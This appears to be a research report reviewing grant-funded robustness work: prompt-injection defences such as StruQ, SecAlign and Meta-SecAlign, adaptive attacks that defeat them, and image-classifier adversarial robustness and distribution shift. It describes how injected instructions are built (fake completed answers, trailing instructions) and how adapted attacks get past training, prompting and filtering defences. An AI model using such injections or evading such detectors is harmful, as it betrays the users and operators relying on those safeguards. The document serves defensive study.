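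The underlying flaw is decades older than language models. Early payphones carried control signals on the same line as the caller's voice, so people could make free calls by playing the right note on a toy whistle. Phone companies fixed this by giving the control signals a separate channel. Wagner's group proposed the same remedy for language models. Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024), in *StruQ*, describe a system that works as follows:

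1. The application sends its instruction and the data separately, and a small program joins them with special markers that have no other use.
2. The program deletes any copies of these markers from the data, so that an attacker cannot fake the start of a new instruction. It repeats the deletion until none are left, because removing one marker can join two fragments into another.
3. The researchers prepare training examples. Half are ordinary ones. In a quarter, they add an unrelated instruction to the data. In the last quarter, they add a fake answer followed by a new instruction, as if the first task were already finished.
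4. They train the model to answer only the instruction in the proper place.

For example, the instruction might be "Summarise this review", with a hotel review that ends "What is the capital of France?" The correct response in training is a summary of the review. The added instructions come from the same collection as the genuine ones, so only their position distinguishes them.

In the tests, the attacker tried to make the model print a particular word. The most effective handwritten attack on an undefended Llama model succeeded 96% of the time, and a warning in the prompt lowered this only to 83%. With StruQ, no handwritten attack succeeded more than 1% of the time. The defence barely changed the models' usefulness. A judge model preferred Llama's answers to a reference model's 67.6% of the time with the defence and 67.2% without it. For Mistral, the figure fell from 80.0% to 78.7% with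 the defence.

Wagner's group also adapted the automatic attack that Kolter had co-written. The attack succeeded 97% of the time without a defence and 58% with StruQ. StruQ had learned to ignore simple, general-purpose injections, but this attack adapts its text to each task.

### Teaching the model what not to answer

*SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) traced part of the weakness to StruQ's training goal. StruQ makes the correct answer more likely, but a language model can produce so many different answers that this hardly affects the probability of the answer the attacker wants. SecAlign therefore trains on both answers, so in the hotel example it makes the summary more likely and "Paris" less likely.

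The method borrows a standard technique for teaching models human preferences. For a text with an injected instruction, let p₊ be the probability of the correct answer and p₋ that of the attacker's answer. Let q₊ and q₋ be the same probabilities before this training began. The training minimises

L = −log S( 0.1 × [ log(p₊/q₊) − log(p₋/q₋) ] )

where S(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). At the start nothing has changed, so the bracket is 0 and L = −log 0.5 ≈ 0.69. If the log-probability of "Paris" then falls by 40 while that of the summary stays the same, the bracket is 40 and L = −log S(4) ≈ 0.02. Making both answers more likely by the same factor would gain nothing. In one experiment, the average log-probability of the attacker's answer was about −140 after StruQ and −300 after SecAlign.

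No one has to label the examples, because the training dataset already contains the correct response to the injected instruction, which SecAlign uses as the answer to avoid.

The strongest of three automatic attacks on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters succeeded 97% of the time without a defence, 45% with StruQ and 8% with SecAlign. Scores on the main test of usefulness did not fall, though two similar models lost two or three points on a test of general knowledge. Chen and colleagues suggested that language models might be easier to secure than image classifiers.

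### The cost to agents

The next paper from the same group and Meta, *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), showed that SecAlign harmed performance much more than these tests suggested. It applied SecAlign to a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and tested the model as an agent, which uses tools to carry out tasks. The model completed 59.8% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard test, without SecAlign and 6.2% with it.

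During training, the injected instruction always came at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In AgentDojo, that was often the user's own request. When the user asked the model to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment, it returned an empty reply.

The researchers put about half of the injected instructions at the beginning of the data and replaced the training answers, which came from an outdated model, with answers from the model they were defending. Either change alone raised the score only to 15.5%, but together they raised it to 84.5%. The defended model did better than the undefended one, which often got stuck repeating the same tool calls. The other models in the study instead lost between one and about two points.

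The table shows how often the strongest attack succeeded in the group's own tests. The models and attacks differ from row to row, so the useful comparison is between the before and after figures within each row.

| Defence | Model | Handwritten attacks, before → after | Automatic attacks, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| StruQ | Llama 7B | 96% → 1% | 97% → 58% |
| SecAlign | Llama 3 8B | 51% → 0% | 97% → 8% |
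| Meta-SecAlign | Llama 3.3 70B | 96% → 0.5% | 98% → 47% |

In AgentDojo, injections succeeded against Meta-SecAlign 1.9% of the time, down from 14.7%. That is still a high rate for an agent that reads email or handles payments. If each attempt has an independent 1.9% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a chance of

1 − 0.981¹⁰⁰ ≈ 85%

of succeeding at least once.

### Attackers who adapt

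The figures for handwritten attacks come from fixed texts, but a real attacker can study the defence and revise the attack. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports tests using attacks revised in this way, in which StruQ, Meta-SecAlign and circuit breakers all failed. It concludes that Meta-SecAlign provides "essentially no protection against adaptive adversaries". Chawin Sitawarin, who had co-written StruQ, worked on these tests.

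They explain the failures with a lesson from image classifiers. Adversarial training had worked for Mądry's group because the group generated new attacks during training, against the current version of the model. Training on a fixed set of attacks had never held up for long. Wagner's group knowingly trained on a fixed set because the automatic attack took more than 30 minutes per example, and generating new attacks throughout training would have needed thousands of hours on graphics processors.

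Tests from 2026 found the same weakness, though not to the same degree. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares several defences on a small open model. On average, the best fixed attack succeeded 21.7% of the time and the best adaptive attack 41.8%. Meta-SecAlign was among the strongest defences against fixed attacks, but adaptive attacks succeeded against this group up to 50% of the time.

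Meta-SecAlign remains the defence that others try to outperform, and *LocalAlign* (2026) calls it the state of the art among defences that retrain the model. It is useful against careless attackers and requires no extra computation when the model runs. An application that handles money or private documents would also need limits on what the model can do.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge in the 2026 revision of their paper that prompt injection "is not solved". Wagner's students have also shown that instructions hidden in pictures can get past the defence. The group has since published two more methods, SecPO and SecOPD, aimed at attackers who adapt.

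### Which papers name Open Philanthropy?

| Paper | Professor | First version | Thanks Open Philanthropy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-based certification | Kolter | June 2022 | No acknowledgements |
| Automatic attack | Kolter | July 2023 | No |
| Circuit breakers | Kolter | June 2024 | No funder named |
| StruQ | Wagner | February 2024 | Yes |
| SecAlign | Wagner | October 2024 | Yes |
| Meta-SecAlign | Wagner | July 2025 | Yes |
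| DecodingTrust | Song | June 2023 | Not known |

Wagner's papers have the clearest link to the funder, but their dates fit the grant poorly. If the three-year grant began in February 2021, it was ending when StruQ appeared, and the other two papers came out later. Berkeley may have spent the money slowly, or the acknowledgements may refer to another award. In the two later papers, the researchers thank Open Philanthropy for supporting "UC Berkeley", without naming Wagner or a particular grant.

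Open Philanthropy was also one of many supporters. StruQ lists support from the US National Science Foundation, OpenAI, Google, IBM and the Department of Homeland Security, among others. A joint programme between Meta and Berkeley supported the two later papers.

The link between Kolter's grant and these papers is weaker. In the automatic attack paper, the researchers thank DARPA, the US Air Force, the Army and the National Science Foundation for funding, and the Center for AI Safety for computing. That paper and the diffusion paper both appeared during the three years of Kolter's grant and fit its subject, so some of the money may have paid for a student's time on them. The circuit breakers paper came out just after the grant was due to end, and a company did most of the work.

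For Song, there is no known link between the grant and any particular paper, including the robustness research with Hendrycks.

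## What did Schmidt, Raghunathan, Jia and Xie produce in their new laboratories?

Ludwig Schmidt, Aditi Raghunathan, Robin Jia and Cihang Xie received about $1.4 million in total in 2021, just over half of it for Schmidt. Most of their best-known papers from the period are about distribution shift rather than adversarial attacks, although only Jia's grant description mentions distribution shift.

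### Why fine-tuning can make a model less robust

Developers usually fine-tune a pretrained model rather than train a large one from scratch. Fine-tuning means training the model further on a smaller set of examples for a particular task. It nearly always improves accuracy on similar examples, but it can reduce accuracy on less familiar ones.

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues explained the loss in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022), using a model simple enough to analyse exactly. The early layers of a network extract features from the input, and the last layer turns those features into an answer. Developers often give the last layer random starting values and then adjust all the layers together.

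Here is a small version of the argument. An input consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the correct answer is 2x₁ + 2x₂. The model computes

answer = v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂)

where b₁ and b₂ belong to the early layers and v is the last layer. Pretraining has already set b₁ and b₂ to 1, so the model would be right on every input if v were 2. In all the fine-tuning examples, however, x₂ happens to be 0.

If the developer trains only v, it reaches 2 and the model is correct for every input. If the developer instead trains everything, starting from v = 0, both v and b₁ grow, but b₂ stays at 1 because the examples carry no information about it. If the training steps are very small, b₁² − v² keeps its starting value of 1. Training stops when v × b₁ = 2, at v ≈ 1.25 and b₁ ≈ 1.60. The model now answers every fine-tuning example correctly, but for x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1 it gives 1.25 instead of 2.

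Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion. They proved that, in two-layer linear networks, it causes errors on unfamiliar data at every point in training, so stopping early does not avoid it. To prevent it, they train the last layer alone first, then the whole network. In the example, v is already 2 when the second stage begins, so no error remains to correct and b₁ stays at 1.

They tested the remedy on ten distribution shifts, five of which appear here:

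| Fine-tuned on | Tested on | All layers | Last layer only | Last layer first, then all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | Photographs, clip art and paintings | 55.5% | 79.7% | 80.7% |
| Satellite images of North America | Satellite images of Africa and Europe | 32.0% | 36.6% | 36.8% |
| Some kinds of animal, such as black bears | Other kinds, such as polar bears | 77.8% | 82.2% | 82.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | STL, a similar collection | 82.4% | 85.1% | 90.7% |
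| CIFAR-10 | A close copy of the CIFAR-10 test | 92.3% | 82.7% | 93.5% |
| Average of all ten shifts | | 59.3% | 66.2% | 68.9% |

The remedy had no cost on familiar data, where average accuracy was 85.7%, compared with 85.1% for ordinary fine-tuning.

Ordinary fine-tuning beat last-layer training on the copy of the CIFAR-10 test, which hardly differs from the original. It also did better when the researchers started from a weaker pretrained model, which had less worth preserving. Both results fit the theory. The distortion was less clear-cut than in the example, where b₂ does not move at all. In the animal test, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images only about 13% further than those of unfamiliar ones.

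An Open Philanthropy fellowship for doctoral students helped fund Raghunathan's work on this paper. The fellowship was separate from the 2021 grant for postdoctoral research at Berkeley. The paper appeared six months after the Berkeley grant was awarded, but all five authors listed Stanford as their university. Raghunathan then moved to Carnegie Mellon, where the larger second grant supported research on adversarial examples.

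### Averaging the old model with the new one

Schmidt's group had worked on the same problem a few months earlier, using CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching pictures with text. CLIP can classify photographs without any training on the classes. It compares a photograph with phrases such as "a photo of a lemon", one for each class, and chooses the closest.

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and then averaged the result with the original:

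θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

Here θ₀ stands for all the weights of the original model, θ₁ for those of the fine-tuned model, and α for the fine-tuned model's share of the mixture. With α = 0.5, a weight that fine-tuning moved from 0.2 to 0.6 becomes 0.4. The researchers recommend α = 0.5 when there is no reason to prefer another value.

They tested the models on ImageNet and on five datasets with shifted distributions, including one of sketches and one of photographs chosen because an older network had misclassified them.

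| Model | ImageNet | Average of five shifts | Sketches | Hard photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.2% | 73.3% | 60.2% | 77.2% |
| Fine-tuned | 86.2% | 68.6% | 57.9% | 65.4% |
| Average of the two (α = 0.5) | 86.8% | 76.9% | 64.7% | 79.9% |

The averaged model performed better than either of the two original models on ImageNet and on the distribution shifts. It also takes no more computation to run than a single model, because it is one ordinary set of weights.

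Accuracy stays high all along the straight line between the weights of the original model and those of the fine-tuned model, which started from the original. This is surprising, since averaging two networks that started from different random values gives a network no better than chance. Wortsman and colleagues leave open why accuracy stays high along the line.

The effect is easier to understand when fine-tuning changes only the last layer, because averaging the weights is then the same as averaging the two models' scores. Suppose the original model gives a sketch of a lemon 5 for "lemon" and 1 for "tennis ball", while the fine-tuned model gives it 2 and 3. The averages are 3.5 and 2, so the averaged model answers "lemon". The more confident model tends to determine the answer, and that was the original model on most of the shifted collections and the fine-tuned model on ImageNet.

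Accuracy on the target task is a poor guide to how much accuracy a model loses on shifted data. Two learning rates (settings for the size of each training step) produced models that differed by 0.3 points on ImageNet but by as much as 8 points on shifted data, so a developer who looked only at ImageNet could easily choose the more fragile model.

These experiments also suggest a limit to Raghunathan's remedy. Wortsman and colleagues started fine-tuning with a good last layer, CLIP's own text-based classifier, and robustness still fell.

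Later researchers used weight averaging both as part of their own methods and as a baseline for comparison. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) combines it with a new fine-tuning method and reports that the new method does better than training a model to imitate a weight-averaged one.

The weight-averaging paper came out in September 2021, a month before the recorded date of Schmidt's grant. The group thanks the US National Science Foundation, DARPA and the Allen Institute for AI for support but does not mention Open Philanthropy. The paper is therefore better evidence of why Schmidt was an attractive choice than of what the grant achieved.

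### What made CLIP robust?

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways, any of which might have made it robust. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tried to separate the effects of these differences. Schmidt was the last author, and the group thanks Open Philanthropy and the National Science Foundation for support.

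Models that do better on ImageNet usually do better on shifted data too, so a fair comparison has to allow for this. The group used a measure called effective robustness:

ρ = accuracy on shifted data − β

where β is the accuracy on shifted data that one would expect from an ImageNet-trained model with the same ImageNet score. On the new ImageNet test that Schmidt had helped collect in 2019, most such models lose about 12 points, while CLIP loses about 6. If both score 75% on ImageNet, they score 63% and 69% on the new test, and CLIP's effective robustness is 6 points.

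The group considered five explanations, starting with the size of the training set. Earlier studies had already provided evidence against this one by showing that training on a random subset of the same data lowers accuracy but doesn't change effective robustness.

To test whether learning from captions makes a network more robust, Fang and colleagues recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs from Flickr. They trained one network on the images with these captions, as CLIP was trained, and another on the same images with the usual class labels. The network that learned from captions was no more robust.

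They then tried the reverse, removing most of the language from a collection on which CLIP does become robust. They took a network trained on about 15 million Flickr pictures without captions and fine-tuned it on the 11% they could label, using the captions only to search for class names. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on shifted data. CLIP trained on the same collection scored 37.9% and 19.9%, with similar effective robustness.

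Besides the choice of images, the remaining explanations were the wording of CLIP's prompts and its training objective. Rewording the prompts, the phrases that CLIP compares with a photograph, raised effective robustness only by lowering accuracy, as did mixing in random guesses. Objectives like CLIP's, which pull matching pairs together and push others apart, brought little or no robustness when researchers used them on ImageNet. Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP's robustness came mainly from the variety of its training images. Captions help indirectly, since they let developers collect varied images without paying people to label them.

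The experiments with captions are convincing because they hold the images constant. They are less direct evidence about CLIP itself because OpenAI kept its 400 million training pairs private, so nobody outside could alter them. The networks that Fang and colleagues trained were also far less accurate than OpenAI's. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) discusses their results and still calls the cause "an open question". Brendel later found that close matches to the test pictures explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage, which is consistent with variety as the explanation.

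### LAION-5B, OpenCLIP and DataComp

If the training images matter most, researchers need a large collection that they can inspect and change. Schmidt helped build two such collections, along with open models trained on this kind of data.

For *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for images with alt-text. Alt-text is the short description a website provides for people who cannot see the picture. They used an existing CLIP model to score how well each image matched its text, and discarded English pairs that scored below 0.28. This step removed about 90% of some 50 billion candidates and left 5.85 billion pairs, of which 2.32 billion are in English. They warned that harmful images would probably get past their filters and advised against using the collection outside academic research.

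OpenCLIP is free software for training models like CLIP. Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues used it in *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (2022) to train models of several sizes on LAION data. One that used OpenAI's largest CLIP design scored 75.2% on ImageNet, compared with 75.5% for OpenAI's own model, and a bigger one scored 78.0%.

They also measured how fast errors fall as the computing used in training, C, increases. The error is roughly proportional to Cᵃ, where a is a negative number. For the open models on ImageNet a was −0.11, so ten times the computing multiplies the error by

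10⁻⁰·¹¹ ≈ 0.78

| Factor by which ten times the computing changes the error | ImageNet | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Open models trained on LAION data | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| OpenAI's models | 0.69 | 0.58 |

OpenAI's models improved faster, especially on shifted data. The model designs were identical and the training was similar, so Cherti and colleagues suspect that the data explains the difference. But the estimate of how fast OpenAI's models improved is based on only three models, and outsiders cannot check the explanation without OpenAI's private images.

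*DataComp* is a contest in choosing training data. Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) fixed the training program and the amount of computing, and invited others to pick the best training set from a pool of 12.8 billion pairs. Contestants can enter at four scales. The smallest needs about four hours on one graphics processor, and the largest took 81 hours on 512 of them. The score is the average result on 38 tests.

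The group's own best entry kept 1.4 billion pairs in which the image closely matched the text and resembled something in ImageNet. A model trained on these pairs scored 79.2% on ImageNet, 3.7 points more than OpenAI's model trained with the same amount of computing. Choosing images that resemble ImageNet's helps on ImageNet, but the selection also gave the best average over all 38 tests.

### Does open data help safety?

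Schmidt's grant was meant to improve AI safety, but this work arguably served mainly to make models more capable. Better training data improves a model at almost everything, and anyone can download the data. Developers trained the image generator Stable Diffusion on parts of LAION-5B, which Schmidt helped to publish. His work therefore contributed to a problem that Mądry's group, also funded by a grant, was trying to reduce: people using Stable Diffusion to edit other people's photographs.

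Schuhmann and colleagues reply that private data sets make it "very hard or even impossible" for outsiders to study a model's behaviour properly. The research on CLIP's robustness supports them, since Brendel's group needed LAION's public collection to delete particular images and retrain CLIP. Companies also had similar data before LAION-5B, including one private set of 6.6 billion pairs, so LAION-5B probably did more to spread existing abilities than to create new ones.

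The reply is strongest for OpenCLIP, which began by reproducing models that OpenAI had already released. It is weaker for DataComp, which aims for a higher average score and discusses robustness only briefly. Gadre and colleagues found that models trained on their pool are more robust than ImageNet-trained ones, as expected of CLIP models. Training on their best selection from the pool, rather than all of it, raised ImageNet accuracy from 72.3% to 79.2% and accuracy on shifted versions of ImageNet from 61.2% to 67.9%, so the gap between the two stayed at about 11 points.

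The DataComp group thanks Open Philanthropy as one of many funders. The acknowledgements for LAION-5B and the OpenCLIP study do not mention it. DataComp therefore has the clearest link to Open Philanthropy of the three projects, though it also has the weakest case as safety research.

### Do models that need fewer examples hold up better?

CLIP's success suggested that models that learn a task from few examples, or none, might cope better with unfamiliar data, because they have little chance to pick up the quirks of a particular data set. Schmidt had co-written a study that found this pattern in question answering. Jia and three Stanford researchers tested how widely it holds for language in *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?* (Liu, Kumar and colleagues, 2022). They used 14 data sets and three tasks: judging whether a review is positive, deciding whether one sentence follows from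 another, and finding the answer to a question in a passage.

They compared models at equal accuracy on familiar data. Suppose two models both reach 85%, one after training on 500 examples and the other after 5,000. The first is more sample-efficient, and if it also scores higher on unfamiliar data, it is more robust. Because two models rarely reach the same accuracy, the researchers trained each one on samples of many sizes and interpolated between the results.

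| Change to the model | Needed fewer examples? | More robust on average? |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model | Yes, on all three tasks | Only on reviews |
| More text in pretraining | Yes, on all three tasks | On reviews and sentence pairs, not on questions |
| Task phrased as a fill-in-the-blank prompt | Yes, when examples were few | Yes, when examples were few |

They did not try prompts on the question task. On the other two tasks, prompts lost their advantage by about 130 examples for reviews and 1,000 for sentence pairs.

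Some data sets also showed the opposite of the average result. Among models trained on single-sentence film reviews and tested on reviews several paragraphs long, the larger ones were less robust. They did better than smaller models on short reviews but no better on long ones. Liu and colleagues concluded that general improvements in learning are unlikely to bring robustness in every setting.

This is a useful warning against generalizing from CLIP, though most of the models were small by later standards and none of the tasks involved writing text. The study closely fits the stated subject of Jia's grant. The researchers thank Open Philanthropy but don't say whose grant they mean, and Percy Liang, a coauthor, had a much larger grant than Jia's.

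Jia later studied what language models memorize from their training text. *Hubble* (2025) is a family of models built for this purpose, with 1.2 billion or 8.3 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. Researchers can compare the two training lengths to test whether models memorize a passage less when it makes up a smaller share of the text. On a standard test of knowledge with four choices per question, the larger model scored 28.0% after the shorter training, little better than guessing, and 53.9% after the longer one. The smaller model never did better than guessing, so it is a less realistic stand-in for the models people use. The work appeared more than a year after Jia's three-year grant was due to end.

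### Are transformers harder to attack?

Xie stayed closest to adversarial robustness. By 2021 several researchers had reported that vision transformers resist attacks better than convolutional networks, the older design. *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) argued that these comparisons were unfair, because they often set a transformer with about 86 million parameters against a convolutional network with 25 million, and the two were also trained differently.

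Xie and three researchers at Johns Hopkins University compared networks of similar size, DeiT-S (a transformer with 22 million parameters) and ResNet-50 (convolutional, with 25 million). Both classified about 77% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly. Without a defence, both fell to zero under Hein's AutoAttack when each colour value could change by 4/255. The researchers then gave both networks adversarial training:

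| Network | Activation function | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.8% | 26.4% |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.4% | 35.5% |
| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.5% | 35.5% |

The transformer's nine-point lead came entirely from its activation function, the operation each unit applies to its input. Convolutional networks usually use ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, so a tiny change in the input can switch a unit's gradient on or off. The slope of the transformer's function, GELU, changes gradually, from about 0.42 at −0.1 to 0.58 at +0.1. Adversarial training uses gradients to find attacks and to correct the network, and it works better when they change smoothly.

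Visible patches gave a similar result. When an attack could change up to 10% of the picture, the transformer classified 47.7% of photographs correctly and ResNet-50 only 19.7%. But researchers usually train transformers on heavily altered pictures, including some in which part of one photograph covers part of another. When ResNet-50 received some of the same training, its score rose to 52.4%. Differences in training might also explain some of the transformers' lead in the MIT group's certified defence against patches.

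The transformer was still more accurate than ResNet-50 under distribution shift, by 9.0 points on the hard photographs and 4.7 points on pictures with altered textures. Further tests indicated that most of this advantage came from the transformer's design, which lets it use information from the whole image when processing each part. The design helped under distribution shift but not against adversarial attacks, which is a reason to treat the two kinds of robustness separately.

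The paper appeared ten months into Xie's first grant. Xie continued to work on adversarial training, receiving a second grant in 2023 and running very large experiments in 2024.

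## Did models become harder to fool while the grants ran?

Image classifiers became harder to fool, within the narrow limits that researchers use for testing. The best CIFAR-10 model classified about 66% of attacked images correctly in early 2021 and about 75% by mid-2024, when the grants were ending. There is no comparable series of figures for language models, and most of the defences put through the toughest re-tests failed. These results don't measure the effect of the grants, because many groups without them worked on the same problems.

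### How RobustBench works

Most of the image figures come from RobustBench, a public ranking that researchers at the University of Tübingen, EPFL in Lausanne and Princeton University launched in 2020. The organisers, who include Hein, run AutoAttack on each model themselves instead of relying on the developers' results.

AutoAttack can still overestimate a model's robustness, so Croce and colleagues made the program warn users when its result may be unreliable and let other researchers submit results from attacks designed for a particular model. The ranking shows AutoAttack's accuracy figure alongside the lowest accuracy anyone has found. For the leading model of March 2021, these were 66.58% and 66.56%.

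The ranking's organisers exclude models whose gradients are zero, whose answers depend on chance, or that solve an optimisation problem each time they classify an image. These features often make attacks fail without making the model much more robust. The rule about chance also excludes randomized smoothing, so the ranking is of little use for measuring progress on guarantees.

### The records from 2021 to 2026

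| | CIFAR-10, changes up to 8/255 | ImageNet, changes up to 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2021 | 65.87%, then 66.56% from March | Probably below 38.6% |
| Start of 2024 | 71.07% | 59.56% |
| June 2024 | 75.28% | 62.12% (71.0% outside the ranking) |
| July 2026 | 75.28% | 62.12% (71.0% outside the ranking) |

On CIFAR-10, the best model's accuracy under attack rose from 66% to 75%. On ImageNet, accuracy under attack started lower and improved faster, but the starting point is uncertain. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* presented 38.61% as a new record in October 2022, so the best result in early 2021 was probably lower.

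ImageNet has two figures for 2024 because the best published result is not on the RobustBench ranking. Xie's group reported that result, 71.0%, in January, using AutoAttack and the same 5,000 test photographs as RobustBench. In June, *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) announced 62.12% as the record, and this was still the highest entry when Bunzel surveyed the ranking in July 2026.

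Bunzel found no model on RobustBench from after 2024. Researchers may have stopped making progress on these tests, or they may have stopped submitting models, since much of the field had moved to language models by then. The unchanged records are therefore weak evidence of a limit on robustness.

Robust models also became better at classifying ordinary photographs. The robust ImageNet models from 2020 averaged 60.25% accuracy on unaltered photographs, 30 points below the best ordinary classifier at the time. Those from 2024 averaged 77.35%, and the gap had shrunk to about 14 points. Progress looks less impressive on CIFAR-100, which has 100 kinds of object instead of CIFAR-10's ten. The most robust CIFAR-100 model classifies 75.13% of ordinary images correctly, but only 44.78% under attack.

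### What made the image models better?

For CIFAR-10, developers added millions of artificial training images, made by image generators, and trained larger networks on them. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how much each of these changes helps. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images, and fitted this formula to the results:

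L = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E

L measures the combined error on ordinary and attacked images, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. A larger network reduces the first term and more images reduce the second, but E remains no matter how much a developer spends. The quality of the generated images affects both B and E.

The formula implies that the network and the training set should grow at nearly the same rate. With 100 times the computing, the best choice is a network about 9 times as large, trained on about 11 times as many images:

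100⁰·⁴⁸ ≈ 9.1 and 100⁰·⁵² ≈ 11.0

By this standard, an earlier record holder was too large for its training set. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computing to train a network less than a third as large on more images, and robust accuracy rose from 70.69% to 71.59%. With more computing, they reached 73.71%.

Amini and colleagues then raised this to 75.28% without retraining the network. Before each activation function, they added a filter that replaces any value close to its usual average with the average itself. For example, if a value averages 2.0 and the filter's range is 0.1, then 1.95 and 2.08 both become 2.0. An attacker's small changes disappear if they stay within that range.

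This last gain may be overstated. The filter's gradient is zero within the range, which could cause gradient-based attacks to miss adversarial examples, as happened with some earlier defences. AutoAttack's gradient-free Square Attack reduces this risk but does not eliminate it.

On ImageNet, much of the early progress came from better training. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, raised the robust accuracy of a small network from 37.1% to 49.5% with no extra photographs and almost no increase in size. The improvement came from four changes:

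| Change | Gain in robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Replacing the network's first layer with two small convolutional layers | 0.5 points |
| Starting from a network already trained on ordinary photographs | 4.6 points |
| Altering the training photographs more heavily, for example by mixing two together | 5.3 points |
| Training for 300 passes through the data instead of 50 | 2.0 points |

The new first layer improved accuracy much more against attacks that the network had not been trained on. Under a limit on the overall distance between the original and the altered photograph, it raised accuracy from 28.9% to 40.2%. With a larger network, the group reached 56.3% accuracy under the usual 4/255 limit, a record at the time.

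The jump to 71.0% came from scale. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a network with a billion parameters on more than a billion images. To reduce the computation needed, they did most of the training with weak attacks on photographs shrunk to 84 pixels across, then finished with a short stage using stronger attacks on larger photographs. They estimate that using full-sized photographs and strong attacks throughout would have taken about 20 times as much computation.

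A larger network helped little without more training images. When Wang and colleagues trained on ImageNet alone, their larger network scored 54.8% under a 20-step attack and a smaller one scored 55.0%. When they trained on about ten times as many images, the larger network scored 60.5% and the smaller one 58.3%.

Two grantees' groups, Hein's and Xie's, produced major ImageNet results, and both thank Open Philanthropy. The images for Xie's largest experiment came from DataComp, which Schmidt had helped create. Other groups set all the CIFAR-10 records in the table, but they relied on adversarial training, which Mądry's group had made effective.

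### How far are classifiers from human performance?

Bartoldson and colleagues' formula predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, even with perfect generated images and unlimited computing. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, hundreds of millions of times the computing used for their record. This would take roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors available in 2024. The prediction extends far beyond the experiments and assumes current methods, so a better training method could make it irrelevant.

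The research team also found that people would not score 100% on the test. Three of its members looked at the 2,629 attacked images that the model that scored 73.71% had got wrong. Assuming people would recognise every image the model got right, their average accuracy on the full test would be 90.46%. Some attacks had changed what the picture showed, so that a horse, for example, no longer looked like one.

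They judged 727 of the images invalid for this reason. Without those images, the model's score rises to

7,371 ÷ (10,000 − 727) ≈ 79.5%

and the human estimate rises to 96.5%. The remaining gap is about 17 points, slightly larger than the gap of 16.75 points on the full test. Removing the unfair images therefore makes the model look better without bringing it closer to people.

The human figures are rough because only three people took part, all of them researchers on the project. The attacks also targeted the model, so attacks designed to fool people might lower the human scores further. Still, the result is evidence against the benchmark's assumption that changes of up to 8/255 never alter the correct answer.

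Robust accuracy is also a narrow way to compare classifiers with people. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), a study of adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers, concludes that a model can resist small changes to an image and still group objects differently from how people do.

### What happened when researchers re-tested language model defences?

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues re-tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each one succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve defences.

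The researchers mainly used automated attackers that generate a text, test it and revise it over many rounds. They also ran a competition in which more than 500 people looked for attacks by hand.

| Kind of defence | How it works | Success rate of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Marks or repeats the genuine instructions, or adds a protective prompt | Above 95% |
| Training | Trains the model on examples of attacks or harmful output | 96% to 100% |
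| Filtering | Uses a second model to detect attacks | 71% for one filter, above 90% for three others |
| Hidden checks | Looks for signs of an attack with a test that the attacker doesn't know about | 76% for one defence, or 95% if the attacker knew its design |

Fixed attacks had made the defences look much stronger. They succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two of the prompting defences, and 2% of the time against Meta-SecAlign, where the new attack succeeded 96% of the time.

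The rates in the table cannot be compared across defences, because the researchers tested the defences in different ways. They also set no tight limit on computing, since they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much work it would take. A defence could therefore count as a failure even if it made attacks require a hundred times more computing.

People attacked language models more successfully than automated search did. On a selection of tasks, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the competition's participants, taken together, succeeded every time. An automated test of a language model can therefore miss attacks that a determined person would find. With image classifiers, however, a program that follows the gradient finds harmful changes far more reliably than a person could.

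### Why is progress on language models hard to measure?

In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that research on attacks and defences has become harder to define, solve and evaluate since it turned to language models. The 2026 version is subtitled "Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress". Carlini and Florian Tramèr co-wrote both this paper and the study of the twelve defences, so the two assessments are not independent.

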